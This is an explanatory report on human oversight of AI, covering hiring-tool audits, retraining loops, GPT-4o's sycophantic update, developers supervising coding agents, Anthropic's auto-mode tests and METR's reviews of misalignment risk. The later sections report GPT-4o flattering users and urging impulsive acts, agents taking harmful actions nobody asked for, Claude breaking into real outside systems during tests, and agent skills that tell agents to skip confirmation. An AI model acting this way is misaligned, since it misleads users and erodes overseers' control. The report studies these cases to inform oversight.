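Inquiries are valuable because they can obtain material researchers rarely see. The Robodebt commission received more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). That evidence is enough to establish who knew what and when. A single well-documented case is enough to disprove the claim that having a reviewer guarantees lawful decisions. To learn how common such failures are, someone has to examine organisations that have not had a scandal.

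### New York City's hiring law and the employers it misses

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, was an early attempt to make employers check hiring tools routinely. Employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

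The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a hiring manager gives the tool's score and her own impression of the video equal weight, the tool falls outside the law and needs no audit.

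An employer can therefore avoid the audit by leaving enough discretion to a person, much as a European employer might try to escape the GDPR's ban. But formal discretion is a poor guide to a tool's influence. Participants in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues were free to ignore the AI but still largely copied its bias. An employer could describe the AI's score in that arrangement as just one factor among several.

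Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A 2024 paper by Wright and colleagues, which *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites on the law's limited effect, calls the result "null compliance". When a company publishes no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its managers keep enough discretion for the law not to apply. Counting published audits therefore cannot establish how many employers comply or how many have a person who really decides.

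Even a published audit can hide discrimination. Audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that the city's guidance appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 50 men and 25 women for a warehouse job, and 25 men and 50 women for an office job. The impact ratio is 0.5 for each job, a large disparity. In the merged data, the tool selects 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

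### The comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcing the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

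If all 17 were real violations, the department's inspectors caught about 6% of them. This estimate is rough because the auditors called the violations "potential" and may have missed some themselves. The inspectors were checking employers' compliance rather than an AI's decisions, but they faced a similar problem of missing information. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. The comptroller also criticises the department's handling of complaints and notes that applicants often do not know an AI tool has screened them.

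The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement could catch more employers without a required audit, but it would not affect employers whose tools fall outside the law because their managers keep enough discretion.

### How organisations staff and measure oversight

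A 2025 audit by the comptroller also examined how four New York State agencies oversaw their own AI between January 2019 and November 2024, according to Government Technology. The agencies were those responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that none of them regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. Some staff had learned how to use the tools, but nobody had been trained on risks such as bias. Only the motor vehicles department had its own policies for overseeing AI, and it exempted its facial recognition system from them.

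These agencies could not have known what share of the AI's mistakes their staff caught, because they were not measuring how many mistakes it made. Four agencies are too few to represent a state government, let alone private companies, and the audit period ended in 2024. But the audit does show that oversight can go unmeasured in ordinary agencies as well as notorious ones.

Since the comptroller first audited its AI governance in 2023, New York City has developed definitions and preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started assessing the risks of its tools. But City & State (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly implemented the audit's recommendations. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*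 (2026) quotes a city spokesperson who said that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase could mean that agencies use more AI, report it more fully, or both.

The evidence on private companies comes mostly from what employees are willing to tell researchers. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people at companies that use AI in their core business. The table lists some of the problems most relevant to oversight and how many interviewees raised each one.

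| Problem | Interviewees who raised it (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Companies rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
| Compliance depends too much on good faith and assumptions | 11 |
| Lines of responsibility need to be clearer | 10 |
| Companies have to trust third parties' compliance blindly | 10 |
| Companies lack tools for assessing AI | 8 |
| Nobody tests systematically for bias | 6 |
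| Auditors face financial pressure to approve | 2 |

The comptroller found the same lack of systematic bias testing in the state agencies. Three interviewees mentioned AI councils or steering committees, so some companies had at least assigned a group to oversee AI.

The counts do not measure how common these problems are, because McCormack and colleagues found the interviewees through their own professional networks, and all worked in Ireland or the UK. None was a machine learning engineer, and their jobs ranged from cybersecurity to marketing and customer support, so some may have known little about how their company tested its models. An interviewee who did not mention bias testing may work for a company that tests thoroughly or for one that has never discussed it.

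## Records of monitoring and retraining after release

A company that does test its AI system still has to decide what to do about the faults it finds. A repair affects every later decision the system makes, so a good one can prevent far more violations than a reviewer who corrects one case at a time, but a bad one can do harm just as widely.

### From a complaint to a retrained model

Suppose several rejected applicants complain to an employer that its hiring tool misunderstood their answers. Repairing the tool takes five steps, and each depends on somebody's judgment:

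1. Triage. A member of staff decides whether the complaints point to a fault in the tool or to a few isolated mistakes.
2. Diagnosis. A technician listens to the recordings and looks for a cause. The transcription module may struggle with a new kind of phone, or the scoring module may penalise accents.
3. Relabelling. Recruiters rescore the affected answers, and the next version learns their scores as the correct ones.
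4. Retraining. The developer decides how many of these examples to add and how much weight to give them.
5. Retesting. A tester chooses what the new version has to pass, and a manager decides whether the results are good enough.

Complaints are a skewed sample of a tool's mistakes. Suppose a faulty update wrongly rejects 100 native speakers and 100 non-native speakers, and 30 of the native speakers complain but only 10 of the others. If the tool is retrained on these complaints, three-quarters of the corrected examples will come from native speakers, and the new version may improve mainly for them. If the tester uses the same 40 complaints, the new version will probably pass because it was trained on them. The retest needs cases that weren't used in retraining, including some from people who never complained.

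### Detecting drift

An employer that waits for complaints may never learn of a fault, because many applicants do not know that a tool rejected them. A technician can look for drift earlier by comparing recent inputs with older ones, for example by checking whether the share of recordings with loud background noise has changed. Software can make this comparison every day without human labels. But a change in the inputs does not prove that decisions have got worse, and a faulty update can make decisions worse while the inputs stay the same.

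To measure violations directly, people have to label a random sample of decisions. Suppose 2% of the tool's decisions are violations and staff check 200 decisions a week, so the sample contains four violations on average. If the technician sets an alarm to go off at nine violations in a week's sample, she will get a false alarm about once a year while the rate stays at 2%. If the rate doubles to 4%, each week's sample has a 41% chance of setting off the alarm, so she will take two or three weeks on average to notice. An alarm set at seven would usually catch the change in the first or second week, but it would go off falsely about every nine weeks.

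Override rates are easier to collect, but they can show no sign of drift. For example, a reviewer who catches 60% of violations and wrongly overrides 5% of sound decisions will override 6.1% of all decisions when 2% are violations. If the violation rate doubles and she grows tired, she might catch only 45% of violations and wrongly override 4.5% of sound decisions. She would still override 6.1% of all decisions, but the violations she misses would rise from 80 to 220 in every 10,000 decisions.

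### How user ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This breached OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it said the update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened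 its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 7 on the main signal and 6 on each of two new signals, while a flattering answer scores 4 on the main signal and 9 on each new one. If the developer adds one new signal at 30% of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher, 6.7 to 5.5. If the developer adds both at 30% each, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.0 to 6.4. A developer who tested the two signals separately would have found no problem with either.

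OpenAI tested the finished update, and most of the results were good. Automated evaluations showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the good scores over the testers' unease and released the update.

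| Stage | Who used their judgment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Users rating ChatGPT's answers | The ratings probably rewarded agreement |
| Trial before release | A small group of users | Their approval favoured release |
| Expert testing | OpenAI's testers | Some gave a vague warning |
| Release decision | OpenAI | It trusted the scores over the warning |
| After release | Staff monitoring early use and feedback | They recognised the fault within two days |

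Human judgment therefore helped cause the fault and also revealed it. The difference is probably that users who click thumbs-up are reacting to one answer, often about themselves, while OpenAI's testers and monitoring staff were considering how the model should behave with everyone.

The user trial was also a poor check on the training because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. OpenAI had no separate test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

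On the Sunday night after the release, OpenAI tried to limit the harm by changing the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was much faster than retraining, but it was possible only because OpenAI still had a version that worked better.

The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from people's impressions. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional trial phase for users to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

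This case doesn't show how much is lost by blocking a release because testers feel uneasy. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it did not report in its account how many of them made testers uneasy. If testers had doubts about every update, their warning about this one was weak evidence of a problem. The accounts also include no figures for how sycophantic the model became, and OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

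### When corrections carry the reviewer's bias

OpenAI's users were rating answers, but a reviewer's overrides can also become training data. Suppose the hiring tool takes *g* points off for an accent. The manager revises its scores, but she leaves a fraction *a* of the deduction in place and takes off *b* points of her own. If the developer trains the next version on her final scores, that version will deduct:

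next deduction = *ag* + *b*

Repeating this many times brings the deduction to *b* / (1 − *a*), whatever it was at the start. The table shows how many points the tool deducts if the first version deducts eight.

| Manager | After one retraining | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 80% of the deduction and adds none | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Keeps 50% and adds 2 points | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4 |
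| Keeps 80% and adds 2 points | 8.4 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 10 |

A manager who would deduct two points working alone can end up with a tool that deducts ten, because each time it is retrained on her corrections, she adds her own bias and passes on most of the bias that earlier versions learned from her. She catches only a fifth of the tool's bias each time, but if she had none of her own, retraining would still slowly remove it.

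Separate studies support the individual links in this loop. In the tissue-sample experiments, unwarned participants kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after the researchers switched the AI off, so people can carry a model's bias into labels they produce without it. In the other direction, Kaya and Bogers suspected that Jobindex's AI had learned a bias from recruiters who could still see names and photos. How much of an AI's bias people leave in place seems to vary a great deal. Participants in the American résumé experiment copied most of it, while the European professionals ignored much of the advice. None of these studies repeatedly retrained a model on its reviewers' corrections, so they do not measure how strong the whole loop is.

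A developer could weaken the loop by having recruiters score some answers without seeing the tool's score, and training the tool only on those answers. This would bring *a* close to zero but leave the recruiters' own bias in the data, so the developer would also need a test set scored by people who do not share that bias.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar risk from careless approval. A tired overseer may accept an AI's plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have studied it and rejected it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those plans make careful checking less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less informative. The argument draws on research on related problems, including sycophancy, and the paper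 does not test this feedback loop on a real system.

The same paper recommends checking approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the system. Besides planting known errors, an organisation could look for reviewers who spend less and less time on each case while approving as many as before. This monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know that their employer times them may keep a file open for longer without reading it.

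### People supervising software agents

The overseer of an AI agent may have to check hundreds of actions, such as file edits and commands, instead of one score. To find out how developers handle this, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 people who used coding agents at work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

The developers supervised agents in four ways. Before starting, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent, sometimes writing the hardest piece of code themselves. They could also watch the agent work, and afterwards they reviewed the result. Most put their effort into planning and final review and rarely watched an agent in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the agents' tasks were small and finished quickly.

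Reviewing the result was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time working out how to make a change as small as a font size. If a developer asked the agent to fix a mistake, she had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. Developers coped by using four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
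- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well enough to check.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations, because nobody can check everything an agent does. But each shortcut can miss a violation. Code that passes every test may still send customers' data to the wrong place if nobody wrote a test for that. The researchers did not count the errors that got past review. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft, and the interviews date from mid-2025, when agents handled shorter tasks.

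Mitchell and colleagues use these interviews, which Passi helped to analyse, in a broader argument that overseeing agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. They extend Bainbridge's point about automation to developers who stop writing code. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen.

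That argument combines loss of attention during a long session, which a break might cure, with loss of skill over months or years. These problems need different evidence. The paper cites research on skill loss in several fields, but it also relies on developers' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well anyone oversees an agent.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study Anthropic released in February 2026 about its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each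 step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Anthropic cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may just have taken time to change the settings to what they wanted.

Later figures are less reassuring about step-by-step approval. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

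To measure the hit rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then ran the same commands through "auto mode", an automated check that decides which actions may go ahead.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
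|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the claim that repeated approval makes people less attentive, though a decline within one session is not evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

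Anthropic published these results to promote auto mode. The experiment probably made people look worse than they are at work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode in this experiment, so the results cannot show which made fewer errors overall.

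Records of real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

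Some users hand over control without knowing it. Agents can load "skills", reusable sets of instructions that other people have written. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined 1.53 million skills in English and found that about 88,000, or one in 17, contained an instruction that loosened human control, for example by telling the agent to skip confirmation. More than two-thirds of these skills did so unconditionally. Most of the loosening came from a few widely copied originals rather than from changes users made to their own copies, so one author's decision can remove a check for many users.

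A person can still stop an agent's work before it does damage, as a human reviewer did with a harmful code submission in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Developers also search records of what their models have done and use AI for most of the reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude online.

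Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to go through about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

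METR also reviews Anthropic's safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that its tests would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

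In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

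The outside reviewer's reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk is low matters as much as the agreement. If the risk is low because a model cannot yet do much damage, the conclusion stops being reassuring when a more capable model arrives. The reassurance might last longer if the risk were low because monitoring reliably caught bad behaviour. A review that reported only whether Anthropic's conclusion was right would not have shown this difference.

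Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked an argument and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

Outside review can change what a developer publishes. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version in line with changes the two had discussed in advance.

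METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the August report's section on the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR had much more access than for its first review. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

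The reviewer's greater access did not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on the same day, explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competing developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to trust its judgment about most of the evidence.
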